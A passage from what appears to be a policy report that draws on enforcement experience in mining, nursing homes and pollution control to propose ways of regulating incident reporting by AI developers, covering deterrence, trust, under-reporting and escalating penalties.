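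Managers who might face prosecution have every reason to say that prosecution damages safety, but inspectors, who had no such motive, agreed with them about the loss of information. Gunningham and Sinclair therefore have good evidence that companies became less open. They have no direct evidence that mines became more dangerous, because the inspectorate had no incident database before Gretley and there were too few deaths each year to show a trend.

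Openness in the earlier period had not kept miners safe either. Companies and inspectors trusted each other while the inspectorate was warning Baryulgil's managers of its visits in advance. A regulator that measures its success by how freely firms talk to it could fail to notice that it has stopped enforcing anything.

Managers resented some prosecutions more than others. They objected to heavy punishment for conscientious people who had made a mistake. Before Gretley, courts in places where safety prosecutions were common had usually imposed small penalties, so employers tolerated a low standard of proof. New South Wales raised the penalties but kept the low standard. An AI law that imposed a severe fine for any late report, whatever the reason, would also combine heavy penalties with a low standard of proof.

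Some of the mistrust had causes other than prosecution. Companies believed that the department had informally agreed to rule changes, such as allowing diesel equipment that was not flameproof, and then broken those agreements. Some inspectors had quoted managers' private remarks in official letters. An AI regulator could easily do similar damage by publishing an engineer's frank early guess about an incident.

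### Trust at head office and at the mine

Mistrust was worst between people who seldom met. Inspectors accused senior executives of cutting staff at the mines and covering up flaws. Several inspectors said they often found basic breaches at mines that had just passed a corporate safety audit. Executives said the relationship was at its lowest point. Mine managers and the inspectors who visited them regularly often got on much better.

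Engineering inspectors kept the most trust. They dealt mainly with electrical and mechanical engineers at the mines, and held meetings about four times a year for representatives of every mine in their district. Attendance was reportedly 95 to 100%. Nobody took minutes, so that people could raise problems without fear of prosecution.

An AI regulator could hold similar meetings between its technical staff and developers' safety engineers, who may be more willing than the legal department to discuss a failure. Holding them without minutes is harder to recommend, because the inspectorate before Gretley had also been close to companies, and outsiders could not see what that closeness concealed. A regulator could keep a confidential record of the technical facts and agree not to use it as evidence unless the firm had lied.

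A minority of mines inspectors stayed on good terms with managers while the department was demanding toughness. They offered advice and warned managers before acting on a serious breach. They then issued a mild notice if the mine agreed to fix the breach, or a formal directive if it refused. One inspector described himself as 80% adviser and 20% policeman. Another waited patiently for a company to deal with a series of similar incidents, and handed the case to the Investigations Unit when it would not. This approach is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommended, although the inspectors based it on experience rather than theory.

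The minority's experience shows how trust can survive a prosecution policy. Whether trust can be rebuilt after it collapses is less certain. Gunningham and Sinclair propose a way to do so but do not show that it works. Under their proposal, the inspectorate would decide whether to prosecute based on the risk a company created, its past record and how blameworthy it was. A company that exposed miners to serious danger could face trial even if nobody was hurt, while a manager who had made an understandable mistake would not. They think a handful of well-chosen prosecutions a year would be enough, because managers are deterred by how likely they believe punishment to be.

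The state's parliament had already created a separate offence in 2005 for reckless conduct that causes a death at work, with fines of up to A$1.6 million for companies and up to five years in prison for individuals. The offence lets prosecutors single out the worst conduct, but it doesn't by itself stop them from charging people with little fault under the older law.

Gunningham and Sinclair note that fines of a few hundred thousand dollars hardly trouble a multinational company, whereas a manager dreads a criminal court even if the fine is small. Personal liability was therefore the sanction that worked best as a threat, but it was also the one that provoked the industry into lobbying for weaker laws. Gunningham and Sinclair are less pessimistic than Christine Parker about a regulator in this position, because the miners' union could supply the political support that Parker thinks regulators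 often lack. But the union's influence depended on the coal market and on which party was in power. AI regulators have no obvious equivalent to a union whose members face the danger every day.

Mistrust can also stop reports before they reach any official. Gunningham and Sinclair's *A Cluster of Mistrust* cites the investigation of a collapse at the Beaconsfield gold mine in Tasmania, which found that mistrust had undermined safety reporting before the collapse. An AI developer whose staff are afraid to tell their managers about an incident will have little to disclose, even if it has a good relationship with the regulator.

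### Sago: two hours before anyone reached the regulator

American mine law gave companies a clear duty to report accidents immediately, but for a long time the penalty for being late was tiny. On 2 January 2006 an explosion at the Sago mine in West Virginia trapped a crew underground, and 12 miners died. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal regulator, later penalised the operator, Wolf Run Mining Company, for its slowness in calling for help. The appeal ruling by Jordan and Nakamura (2013), two members of the commission that reviews such penalties, sets out the morning almost minute by minute:

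| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6:26 | The mine explodes with 29 miners underground |
| 6:36 | A foreman phones managers, tells them of an explosion and asks for mine rescue |
| 7:15 to 7:23 | Managers who have gone underground tell colleagues to call the authorities |
| 7:24 to 7:28 | A company official, at home, leaves messages for senior executives |
| 7:50 | The official leaves a message at an MSHA supervisor's home |
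| 8:04 | The official first tries to reach the mine rescue team |
| 8:32 | The official has reached another MSHA supervisor, who bars entry to the mine |
| 8:37 | The official reaches mine rescue |

MSHA's local offices were closed for a public holiday, but its headquarters had a toll-free number, which the official never called. It is unclear whether a faster call would have saved anyone. The rescue team reached the mine shortly before noon, but MSHA monitored the air for dangerous gases and did not let the team enter until 5:25 p.m.

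MSHA proposed a penalty of $1,500 for the late report to the agency and $13,000 for the late call to mine rescue. A judge cut these to $1,000 and $10,000. He reasoned that the duty to report began only at 7:23, because a company may investigate an event before reporting it. Jordan and Nakamura disagreed and restored the original sums. They held that companies may investigate first, but only in good faith and without delay. By 6:36 the managers had heard from a man the blast had knocked down. The Sago rule would let an AI developer take time to find out whether a reportable incident had happened, but not to finish investigating it before reporting.

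The commissioners disagreed about why the managers had waited. A miner testified that the official had said MSHA would shut them down once it knew. Jordan and Nakamura inferred that the company had apparently delayed on purpose to avoid a closure order, and treated this as making the offence worse. Michael Young, dissenting, thought the managers were trying to save their colleagues. The superintendent's uncle and the foreman's brother were both in the missing crew, and when the official mentioned the closure order, the superintendent told him to make the calls anyway. Commissioners with a full trial record still disagreed about the motive almost eight years later, so a regulator can't expect to settle it in the first week. All three agreed that the report was late, so at least the penalty for lateness need not wait.

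These managers feared the closure order rather than a fine. MSHA's power to keep people out of a dangerous mine is meant to protect them, but it may have discouraged the call. The same could happen if an AI regulator can suspend a model on the day it learns of an incident. That power may still be necessary, but officials can reduce the problem by explaining in advance when they would suspend a model and how quickly they would lift the suspension.

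### The 15-minute rule

Congress responded within six months with the *Mine Improvement and New Emergency Response Act of 2006*, which gave mine operators 15 minutes to notify MSHA of a death, or of an injury or entrapment that could reasonably prove fatal. The Act set the penalty for missing the deadline at $5,000 to $60,000. Later adjustments raised the range to $7,555 to $90,649, according to the August 2026 text of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Unwarrantable failure and immediate notification*.

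The 15-minute deadline was a clear improvement on "immediately", a word lawyers had argued over for years. The minimum penalty also prevents a judge from reducing the amount to $1,000 out of sympathy. But the 15 minutes begin only when the operator "realizes" what has happened, so an operator that is slow to find out has longer to report. The special penalty range also excludes accidents in which nobody was killed, trapped or badly hurt. Once an operator has missed the deadline, the Act sets the same range whether it calls after an hour or after a day, although officials could choose a higher figure within that range for a longer delay.

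### Upper Big Branch: hazards left out of the official book

On 5 April 2010 a coal dust explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, also in West Virginia, killed 29 miners. It was the worst American coal mine disaster in 40 years. The mine belonged to a subsidiary of Massey Energy. Investigators from the Mine Safety and Health Administration found that the company had kept two sets of books. The law requires mine operators to list every hazard in an examination book that inspectors and miners can read. Massey often recorded hazards only in its internal production and maintenance records. Some of these hazards, such as missing water sprays on the cutting machine, matched conditions that led to the explosion.

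An MSHA official explained in Safety+Health's *MSHA: UBB had two sets of books* that a company may keep as many records as it likes, provided the official one is complete, so the second book was not an offence in itself. Government Executive's *Mine safety agency offers self-criticism in probe of 2010 disaster* (2011) reports testimony that managers knew chronic hazards were going unrecorded. Staff at an AI developer will also write more candidly in internal tickets and chat logs than in anything the company sends to a regulator. If regulators had the power to compare those records with the company's incident reports, omissions would be much riskier for the company.

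Massey closed off other sources of information too. Guards alerted miners underground when inspectors arrived, which gave them time to hide or fix violations. Managers threatened people who stopped production for safety reasons. In about four years, MSHA's anonymous telephone line received no complaints about conditions underground at the mine. An audit after the explosion found that the mine had twice as many accidents in 2009 as it reported. A regulator looking only at complaints and reported accidents would have thought the mine safer than it was.

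MSHA inspected the mine often but was lenient with a company that kept offending. According to the Center for Effective Government's *MSHA Failed to Watchdog Deviant Mine Company*, inspectors spent 1,854 hours there in 2009, nearly twice as many as in 2007. They wrote 515 citations and orders that year, including 48 orders withdrawing miners because of repeated serious violations. Proposed penalties for 2009 and early 2010 came to almost $1.1 million. Massey faced a steady run of modest fines with no serious penalty behind them, which was the arrangement Ayres and Braithwaite thought worst.

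Heavy sanctions came only after the deaths. MSHA issued the company 12 citations and orders for violations that contributed to the explosion and classed nine as flagrant, its most serious category. One of the nine was for warning miners about inspections, and four were for failing to examine the mine properly and to record and correct hazards. Alpha Natural Resources, which bought Massey in 2011, reached a $209 million settlement with the Justice Department that December. The settlement covered penalties, payments to the families and safety spending, and in return prosecutors agreed not to charge the company.

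Individuals also went to prison. The mine's security chief, Hughie Elbert Stover, had told investigators that company policy forbade guards to warn of inspections, although he had personally ordered them to give such warnings. He received three years in prison for lying and for having security records destroyed. The mine's superintendent received 21 months. In 2015 a jury convicted Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to break mine safety standards, but acquitted him of charges that he had misled investors and the securities regulator. He received a year in prison and a $250,000 fine.

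Blankenship's sentence was shorter than Stover's largely because wilfully breaking a safety standard was only a misdemeanour, with a maximum of one year for a first conviction, while lying to federal investigators was a felony. Punishing lies more severely makes some sense for disclosure, since a regulator can't work if people lie to it. But it also means the heaviest punishment can fall on whoever spoke to the investigators rather than on the executive who ran the company.

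### Why the strongest power went unused

Since 1977, MSHA had been able to impose much stronger sanctions on mines with a "pattern of violations". ProPublica reports that these could include shutting the mine. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010) explains why the agency had never fully applied them to any mine.

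MSHA took almost 13 years to write the rules. When it finished them in 1990, it had restricted itself in two ways that Congress had not asked for. It would count only citations that were final after any appeal, and it would warn a mine and give it a chance to improve before declaring a pattern. Critics pointed out at the time that the first restriction gave companies a reason to contest every serious citation. MSHA replied that such a severe sanction called for clear notice.

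For the next 17 years, district offices screened mines by their own methods and never put one on pattern status. In 2007 MSHA introduced a computer model to do the screening. The results between 2007 and 2009 show how a power can disappear through a series of small decisions:

- The model picked out 89 mines with a potential pattern of violations.
- MSHA sent warnings to 68 of them. It dropped 10 of the others because managers, worried about staff time, had limited how many mines each office could put forward.
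- After the warning period, district managers recommended nine mines for pattern status.
- MSHA issued one notice, in 2008, and then did not enforce it because the review commission had softened some of the citations behind it.

Companies could see that MSHA never imposed the sanction, although most of these decisions had a reason. In three of the nine cases, the department's own lawyers doubted the citations and got some of them downgraded. Six mines avoided a warning because they had recently improved, which is what the process was meant to achieve. MSHA also told the auditors that eight of the ten mines excluded by the limits had since reduced their rate of serious violations.

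Mines could leave the warning stage fairly easily. A mine had to cut its rate of serious violations by 30%, or down to the national average for similar mines, by the end of one inspection. It got more time if it submitted a written improvement plan. Plans ranged from a one-page memo to a document of more than 80 pages, and MSHA did not approve them or check whether mines carried them out. An AI regulator that accepts a promise to fix incident reporting should at least test later whether the new system works.

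Upper Big Branch did not even receive a warning, because a computer program error left it off the last list before the explosion. When the auditors corrected the faults they had found and ran the program on data from May 2010, it listed 21 mines instead of 17. A warning months before the explosion might have led Massey to clean up the mine for a while but, judging by MSHA's record, would probably not have led to pattern status.

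Detection was also slow. On 15 March 2010 an inspector collected samples to check whether the mine had spread enough crushed limestone to stop coal dust from exploding. The agency's laboratory finished its standard tests on 7 April, two days after the disaster. Results normally took two or three days in summer but could take two or three weeks in winter, when the danger of an explosion was greater. ISHN's *MSHA inspectors failed to follow policy prior to UBB tragedy* (2012) reports that MSHA's internal review later found further faults at the agency.

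The restriction to final citations is the part of this history that AI regulators should most avoid repeating. If a regulator could escalate sanctions only after a final decision, a developer with good lawyers could keep its first disclosure failure under appeal for years, and the regulator would have to treat each later failure as if it were the first. The regulator could instead count recent findings provisionally and reverse the escalation if the developer wins its appeal.

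### Putting safety records in financial reports

After Upper Big Branch, Congress also tried a sanction that didn't need inspectors. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the US securities regulator to include their safety records in their financial reports. MSHA already published the same records. In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) could therefore study the effect of also publishing them in financial reports.

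Researchers compared mines whose owners had to comply with mines whose owners did not. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* gives the results from a version of the study covering 151 registered owners. At the mines whose owners had to comply, citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. These mines also became less productive, which suggests the owners were paying for real changes rather than better paperwork.

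Investors seem to have been the reason. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the research, found that a company lost 0.39% of its value on average when it disclosed an imminent-danger order. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $3.9 million, or 65 times the highest penalty Congress set in 2006 for reporting a fatal accident late. Stock market reactions and changes in mutual funds' holdings also suggest that more investors noticed safety problems once companies included them in financial reports.

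Part of the fall in injuries could be due to under-reporting, since mines supply those figures themselves and Upper Big Branch had left out half its accidents. But citations fell by a similar amount, and they are harder to hide because inspectors write them. Under-reporting is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

The method should work for AI developers whose shareholders pay attention. However, much of what mine owners had to publish came from inspectors who had been underground, and AI companies have no equivalent. If an AI developer alone decides what goes into its incident record, a fall in its share price after each disclosure gives it another reason to leave incidents out.

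## Nursing homes: how inspectors treat offenders and what homes leave unreported

Gunningham and Sinclair had too little data to tell whether prosecutions made mines more dangerous. Toni Makkai, John Braithwaite and Valerie Braithwaite, who studied Australian nursing homes, had a compliance score for every home and, for many of them, a second score from about two years later. They could therefore check whether homes improved after inspectors treated them in a particular way.

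### Scoring 410 homes

In the 1980s the Australian press exposed nursing homes where residents lay for hours in urine-soaked sheets or had bed sores the size of a fist. The federal government responded in 1987 with 31 standards covering health care, safety, privacy, dignity and residents' freedom of choice. Inspectors rated each standard as met, met in part or not met, which gave every home a score between 0 and 31.

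Braithwaite and Makkai (1991), in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, used these scores for 410 homes around Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Adelaide. They chose 242 at random, and 96% of the homes selected agreed to take part. The other 168 were homes that inspectors also visited in the same areas. Between May 1988 and March 1990, interviewers questioned each home's director of nursing, who ran the home, after its first inspection under the new standards.

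The scores were unusually reliable. A team of at least two inspectors spent an average of 6.5 hours in each home and had to agree on a rating for every standard. When nurses employed by the researchers joined inspections and rated the homes independently, their scores correlated with the inspectors' at 0.93 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average home scored 26.

Conditions in these homes also favoured deterrence. They had about 40 employees each and hardly any middle managers, and 76% of directors agreed that they had the final say on most important decisions. A director who feared a sanction could therefore usually order the change that would avoid it. At a frontier developer, the executive who worries about a fine may be several levels above the engineer who first notices an incident.

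### Fear of sanctions explained very little

In the simplest theory of deterrence, the deterrent effect is the product of the chance that officials detect a breach, the chance that they then punish it, and the severity of the punishment. Braithwaite and Makkai asked directors to estimate all three for each sanction their home could face. They set the severity of losing federal funding for new admissions at 1, and directors rated the other sanctions relative to that.

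| Sanction | Median severity |
|---|---|
| Prosecution and a A$2,000 fine | 0.5 |
| No federal funding for new admissions | 1 |
| Loss of the annual funding increase | 2 |
| Loss of all federal funding | 5 |
| Loss of the licence | 8 |

On average, directors put the chance that federal officials would discover six continuing breaches at 76%, and the chance of losing all federal funding if the home had not fixed them within a year at 42%. For a director who held these views and gave the median severity rating of 5, the expected severity was 0.76 × 0.42 × 5, or about 1.6. That is worse than the certain loss of funding for new admissions. The researchers thought directors overestimated the risk, so if fear produced compliance, both fear and compliance should have been high.

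Homes whose directors expected harsher or more certain punishment complied no better than others. The one partial exception was the perceived chance of detection by state officials, who kept some older powers of their own. Its correlation with compliance was about 0.1, which explains roughly 1% of the variation between homes, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once the model included every sanction.

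Braithwaite and Makkai tried eight times to find conditions under which deterrence theory held. They looked separately at profit-making homes, at directors who had thought about the legal consequences, at directors with little belief in the standards, and at the 64 directors who owned all or part of their home. Among those owners, even the prospect of a year in jail for the proprietor had no significant effect.

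The study compares people with different beliefs about the same sanctions. It can't show what would happen if the government abolished those sanctions, because every home was subject to them. Some directors admitted that their probability estimates were wild guesses, which would hide a weak effect. Federal officials also hadn't yet taken formal action against any of the homes under the new standards, so directors were judging a threat they had never seen carried out.

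Using the follow-up inspections, Makkai and Braithwaite (1994), in *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, again found partial support for the certainty of detection as a deterrent. Summarising the results in *Regulating Aged Care*, Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007) add that threats improved compliance among cool, calculating directors and reduced it among emotional ones. Averaging the two groups would hide these opposite effects and make threats look useless. The later result needs some caution, because the first survey looked for a difference of this kind and did not find one.

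Their colleague Ann Jenkins found a similar split among managers. Those who were confident in their own abilities responded to legal threats by complying, while less confident ones tended to give up. A threat might therefore work on a developer with a capable safety team but backfire on one already struggling to understand its own systems.

American nursing homes are penalised much more often, but nobody knows how well the penalties deter. The federal agency imposed $204 million in civil penalties in 2023, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), which found little evidence about their effect. Schumacher, who analysed the penalties, says in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Patrick Schumacher on the Role Of Civil Monetary Penalties* that most came to less than half a percent of a home's revenue, which is under $50,000 for a home that takes in $10 million a year.

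Research on other industries gives no more support for relying on a single sanction. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, 2016) reviewed studies of corporate crime and concluded that regulators probably have the largest effect when they combine measures. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016) quotes the review's finding that single strategies had little or no deterrent effect on companies or individuals.

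### Trust and openness

Inspectors' behavior might distinguish good homes from bad ones, even if fear of sanctions did not. In *Trust and Compliance* (1994), Braithwaite and Makkai found that compliance improved after inspections in which managers believed officials had treated them as trustworthy. They take this as support for responsive regulation.

However, good homes may earn better treatment. *Trust and Compliance* reports that inspectors were more distrustful and interventionist towards homes that seemed likely to slip into poor care. Measuring the change in compliance, rather than its level, removes part of this problem, but a manager who was already putting things right may still have found the inspector easier to get on with.

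Rickwood and Braithwaite (1994), in *Why Openness with Health Inspectors Pays*, examined the quality of the information that inspectors obtained from the same 410 homes and found that poor homes tended to be more secretive than good ones. A regulator can use this correlation without knowing its cause. If one AI developer files frank reports of minor failures and a similar developer files nothing, the regulator should visit the silent one first.

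### Disapproval without rejection

Inspectors could show trust without overlooking bad care. John Braithwaite's theory of reintegrative shaming holds that people are most likely to reform when others condemn what they did but still treat them as worthwhile members of the community. Stigmatising treatment condemns the person as well as the act, while tolerant treatment accepts the person with little criticism of the act.

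*Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994) sorted Australian inspection teams into these three groups by their beliefs about how to enforce the law, and compared what happened to the homes they visited:

| Inspectors' approach | Compliance about two years later |
|---|---|
| Strong disapproval, then acceptance | 39% better |
| Tolerance and understanding | Worse, by an amount between the other two results |
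| Strong disapproval and stigma | 39% worse |

The 39% probably refers to the gap between a home's score and full compliance. It can't refer to the whole score, because the average home already had 26 points out of 31. For the average home, 39% of the gap would be about two points, which fits the scale of the chart Braithwaite and colleagues publish. An inspection could plausibly shift two standards out of 31, though that is still a large result for a single visit.

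One of the journal's referees doubted that one inspection could do so much. The researchers reply that the visit is only the start, because staff meetings and quality committees go on discussing what the inspectors said. They also give the example of tying residents to beds and chairs. Inspectors had grumbled about this for some time, but when they made it absolutely clear that it was unacceptable, homes cut its use by much more than 39% in a year.

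This approach can sound severe. A Chicago inspector told the staff of a failing home that he had found new problems as well as old ones they hadn't corrected, and that one more bad visit would bring them close to a provisional licence. He then said they seemed like nice people and he would hate to see that happen. A Massachusetts inspector warned colleagues not to smile while giving bad news, because managers would later say they hadn't realised it was serious. A Melbourne inspector advised leaving if a meeting turned into shouting and starting again the next day.

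The researchers measured compliance before and after inspections, and they classified inspectors by what the inspectors believed. This avoided relying on directors, who might call a polite inspector a bully after a bad report. But the inspectors' manner may not have caused the change in compliance, because nobody assigned the teams to homes at random, and Braithwaite and colleagues acknowledge that they could not run randomised trials. Stigmatising teams may have worked where homes were getting worse anyway. Government inspectors also produced the compliance ratings, and those who believe in giving people a second chance might be readier to see improvement, although the high agreement between independent raters makes a large bias less likely.

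Reintegrative shaming had an effect only when the home and the inspectors had an existing connection, which strengthens the causal reading. The theory predicts this, because disapproval matters more when it comes from someone whose opinion you value. In *Shaming, Shame and Recidivism*, Harris (2007) tested the theory with a survey of 652 Australian tax offenders about how they felt the authorities had treated them, and the results were also consistent with it.

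Braithwaite and colleagues conclude that constantly rotating inspectors is a mistake. They suggest pairing an inspector who knows the home with one who doesn't, which preserves the relationship while adding an outside view. An AI regulator could easily do the same. After a late report, the official who knows the firm could tell its safety director plainly that the delay left other people at risk, and ask what will change. Once the firm has made the change, the official could stop raising the matter.

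### When the paperwork replaces the purpose

A home can also satisfy an inspector without improving its care. *Regulating Aged Care* calls this ritualism, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for accepting the official method of reaching a goal while losing interest in the goal.

Inspectors privately thought that one American home should close. It had been ordered to write goals into its residents' care plans, and staff wrote that one resident would smoke in the room only three days a week and that another would keep food out of a purse a few days a week. The home's blank medication sheets already carried the signatures of a doctor and a pharmacist. Where inspectors counted attendance at activities, managers had an incentive to wheel in sleeping residents.

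Regulators encourage this by adding rules. After a scandal, campaigners want quick action, and a new documentation requirement costs politicians almost nothing. Companies also ask for more detailed rules, because they think vague ones lead to unfair ratings. By the late 1980s, inspectors in most American states had to check about a thousand federal and state requirements, and they coped by ignoring most of them. One inspector said his state's inspectors repeatedly used about 10% of its rules and never cited most of the others.

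Long checklists produced some strange results. A Chicago team rated all of a home's dietary standards as met because the problems looked too serious to investigate in the time available. Two weeks later, a dietitian found that the home failed many of them. In New York, an inspector noticed poor care while watching staff treat a pressure sore. Evaluators counted this as an error because the protocol called only for checking the patient's chart. Australian inspectors had just 31 broad standards, so they had time to discuss the evidence for each one, and their ratings were far more consistent.

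Incident reporting is especially vulnerable to ritualism because the regulator sees the form but usually not the incident. A developer can complete the form on time, give "unexpected model behaviour" as the cause and promise better monitoring, even if nobody at the firm has learned why the system failed. If officials judge firms by how many reports they file, some will file many trivial ones, much as the nursing homes might fill an activities room with sleeping residents.

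The nursing-home evidence supports using a short form with a few broad questions, which officials follow up in conversation. The reporting deadline should still be as precise as the 15 minutes given to American mine operators, and the law should clearly define which incidents must be reported.

A recent study, *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that American nursing homes improved on several important measures for an inspection, but that nearly all of the improvement disappeared as soon as it was over. Federal rules call for an inspection every nine to fifteen months, so managers can guess roughly when to expect one. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that homes slackened just after an inspection, when another was unlikely.

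Residents died at the highest rate when an inspection was least likely and staffing effort was weakest, according to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy. Shi argues that making inspections harder to predict could save as many lives as making them more frequent, at almost no extra cost. Officials who audit a developer's incident logs should likewise avoid doing so at the same time each year.

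### A pyramid of supports

Punishment does little to improve a home that already meets the minimum standard but could do better. *Regulating Aged Care* therefore adds a second pyramid, of praise and rewards, beside the enforcement pyramid. At the base, inspectors talk to a home about something it does well. They then praise its progress informally, and later offer prizes or grants of increasing size. At the top is the equivalent of an Academy Award, for work that raises the standard of the whole industry.

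The book puts rewards and sanctions on separate pyramids so that misconduct never leads to a payment. If rewards sat between persuasion and fines on the original pyramid, a calculating firm would refuse to be persuaded until it had collected its reward. Under the book's design, a home that lets its care deteriorate moves up the pyramid of sanctions and receives no rewards. Prizes go to the best performers, while most grants go to weak homes that have already begun to improve and need money to continue.

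Skilled self-promoters could still win prizes they don't deserve. Braithwaite and colleagues suggest gathering outside evidence, such as resident surveys run by independent consultants, and having an academic assess it. They also want residents, families and staff to comment on which improvements the regulator should support.

For AI incidents, a regulator might give public credit to a developer that explains a near miss well enough for its competitors to fix the same weakness. It might also give technical help to a small firm that has started to build a proper logging system. Neither reward should depend on the number of incidents a firm reports, or firms would have a reason to manufacture them. The proposal's main weakness is limited evidence. Studies in the series linked praise to better compliance, but the authors present the full pyramid of supports as a hypothesis. Prizes would also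 probably matter less to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars than to a nursing home.

According to the book, English inspectors had limited formal powers, so they escalated by involving other organisations that could put pressure on a home. An AI regulator with a low maximum fine could similarly inform a developer's large customers or insurers, if the law allowed it to share the report.

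### The falls that homes left out

None of this research shows how many incidents homes failed to report. Unreported falls can be counted because a resident who breaks a hip usually goes to hospital, and the hospital's bill is a record the home doesn't control. That bill can be compared with the assessments American homes submit to the government, where they must record falls that cause major injury. The government uses these assessments to publish fall rates and calculate each home's star rating.

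In 2020 Prachi Sanghavi, Shengyuan Pan and Daryl Caudry matched the two sets of records for 2011 to 2015. Hospital claims showed 150,828 major-injury falls among nursing-home residents covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly serves older people. Homes had reported 57.5% of them, leaving about 64,000 unreported. The reporting rate was higher for long-stay residents (63%) than for short-stay residents (47%), and higher for white residents (59%) than for others (46%).

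Reporting had hardly improved a decade later. In September 2025 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found that homes had failed to report 43% of the falls that put Medicare patients in hospital with major injuries. The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported these falls.

Such ratings can mislead families. If one home has ten serious falls and reports three, while another of the same size has five and reports them all, the first looks safer. A public table of AI incidents would have the same defect if it ranked developers by the number they disclosed. An honest firm could rank last, which would encourage its competitors to disclose less.

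The matched records show that reports are missing but not why. Some staff may have filled in the assessment carelessly or misunderstood the rules, and others may have wanted to protect the home's rating. Either way, an independent record lets a regulator estimate the share of incidents that go unreported. For AI, the closest equivalents to hospital bills are probably security logs kept by cloud companies and complaints from the owners of affected systems. A regulator could sample these each year and check how many had a matching report from the developer.

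### Australia's Serious Incident Response Scheme

Since April 2021, Australia's Serious Incident Response Scheme has required residential aged care providers to notify the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission of eight kinds of incident. They include neglect, unexpected deaths, unlawful sexual contact, unexplained absences and the improper use of restraint. The government extended the scheme to home care in December 2022 and kept it in the new Aged Care Act, which took effect in November 2025.

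The deadline depends on how serious the incident is. Providers have 24 hours to report a "priority 1" incident, a category that covers every unexpected death and any reportable incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, an injury needing treatment. They have 30 days to report the rest. The words "could reasonably have caused" put some near misses under the 24-hour deadline, an approach AI laws could copy.

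The Commission has a nearly full enforcement pyramid. It can order a provider to correct a failure, accept a legally binding promise to do so, or ask a court for a civil penalty. Under the new Act it can also suspend or revoke the provider's registration.

Even a good reporting law fails if information doesn't reach the manager who files the report. *Regulating Aged Care* describes a Texas home where, in 1993, two nurse's aides told their supervisor that they suspected a male aide of sexually assaulting a resident. The supervisor ignored them and went shopping for wallpaper, and the nurse in charge dismissed the physical evidence as an infection. Complaint lines are no substitute for staff reports, because the most badly abused residents fear retaliation. The book therefore recommends that the law require staff to report suspected abuse. Australia's scheme protects staff from reprisals for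 disclosing incidents, and engineers at an AI developer would need the same protection to go to the regulator when a manager refuses to report an incident.

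## Environmental regulation: escalating penalties and discounts for self-reporting

American factories have had decades of experience with pollution fines, whereas the directors of Australian nursing homes were judging sanctions they had never seen federal officials use. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes records of its inspections and fines, which economists have used to estimate the effects of escalating penalties and to see which firms report their own violations when EPA offers a discount on fines.

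### How EPA treats repeat violators

EPA leaves much of the enforcement of the Clean Air Act to state agencies, within a federal system that classes each plant as in compliance, a regular violator or a "high priority violator". From 2007 to 2013, the period Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) studied in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, a plant could become a high priority violator by meeting any one of 15 criteria. Some described a single serious breach, such as failing to get the permit required for a major new source of pollution. Another covered any "chronic or recalcitrant violator". A substantial failure in monitoring, record-keeping or reporting could also qualify, so bad disclosure alone could put a plant in the top category.

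High priority violators face more inspections, higher fines and fixed deadlines for putting things right. They leave the category only after resolving every outstanding violation, including those too minor to have put them there. An earlier draft by Blundell and colleagues gives the quarterly averages:

| | In compliance | Regular violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
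| Average fine, counting plants that paid nothing | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance of a new violation | 0.3% | 3.2% | 9.3% |

Some of this increase reflects worse behaviour rather than harsher treatment of the same behaviour. The history of one Texas oil refinery shows harsher treatment of similar behaviour. In 2011 workers closed a valve that should have stayed open, and the resulting leak released benzene and other chemicals. The refinery became a high priority violator. When it had a minor release the next year, much like earlier ones, the regulator doubled the fine because of the refinery's status. The higher fines and closer scrutiny continued until the refinery had invested twice in pollution control and monitoring. By 2013 it had returned to ordinary treatment. This resembles a slower form of tit-for-tat, in which the firm has to fix the problem before the regulator relents.

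EPA also kept a "watch list" of high priority violators that were slow to fix their violations. Reporters obtained it under freedom of information law, and the publicity brought pressure from local politicians and environmental groups. In 2014 EPA abolished the list and narrowed the criteria for high priority status.

### Harrington's argument

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why firms complied with pollution rules much of the time, even though the EPA rarely pursued the violators it found and the expected penalty for those it did pursue was small compared with the cost of complying. He argued that a regulator can get more compliance from limited fines if it bases its scrutiny on each firm's past conduct.

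In the model, the regulator keeps firms in a good group, which it inspects rarely, and a target group, which it inspects often. It moves a firm to the target group after catching it in violation, and may move it back after an inspection finds it complying. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model with these numbers:

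| | Good group | Target group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection in each round | 20% | 50% |
| Fine if caught | 50 | 300 |

Suppose complying costs a firm 200 a round, a target-group firm that passes an inspection has a 90% chance of release, and the firm values the next round at 90% of the present one. A firm in the target group expects to pay 0.5 × 300, or 150, if it violates. That is less than 200, so if it thought only about the current round it would violate. Over the long run the comparison changes:

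- If it violates in every round, it pays an average of 150 each time, which is worth 1,500 today.
- If it complies until the regulator releases it, and violates only in the good group, its costs are worth about 877 today.

The firm therefore complies, even though complying costs more than the expected fine. It pays an extra 50 for a 45% chance of leaving the target group, and leaving is worth much more than that. Economists call this leverage.

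A regulator's leverage depends on how readily it forgives. If the chance of release after a good inspection falls from 90% to 10%, complying until release costs the firm about 1,737, and the firm does better by violating forever. John Scholz objects to permanent blacklists for the same reason.

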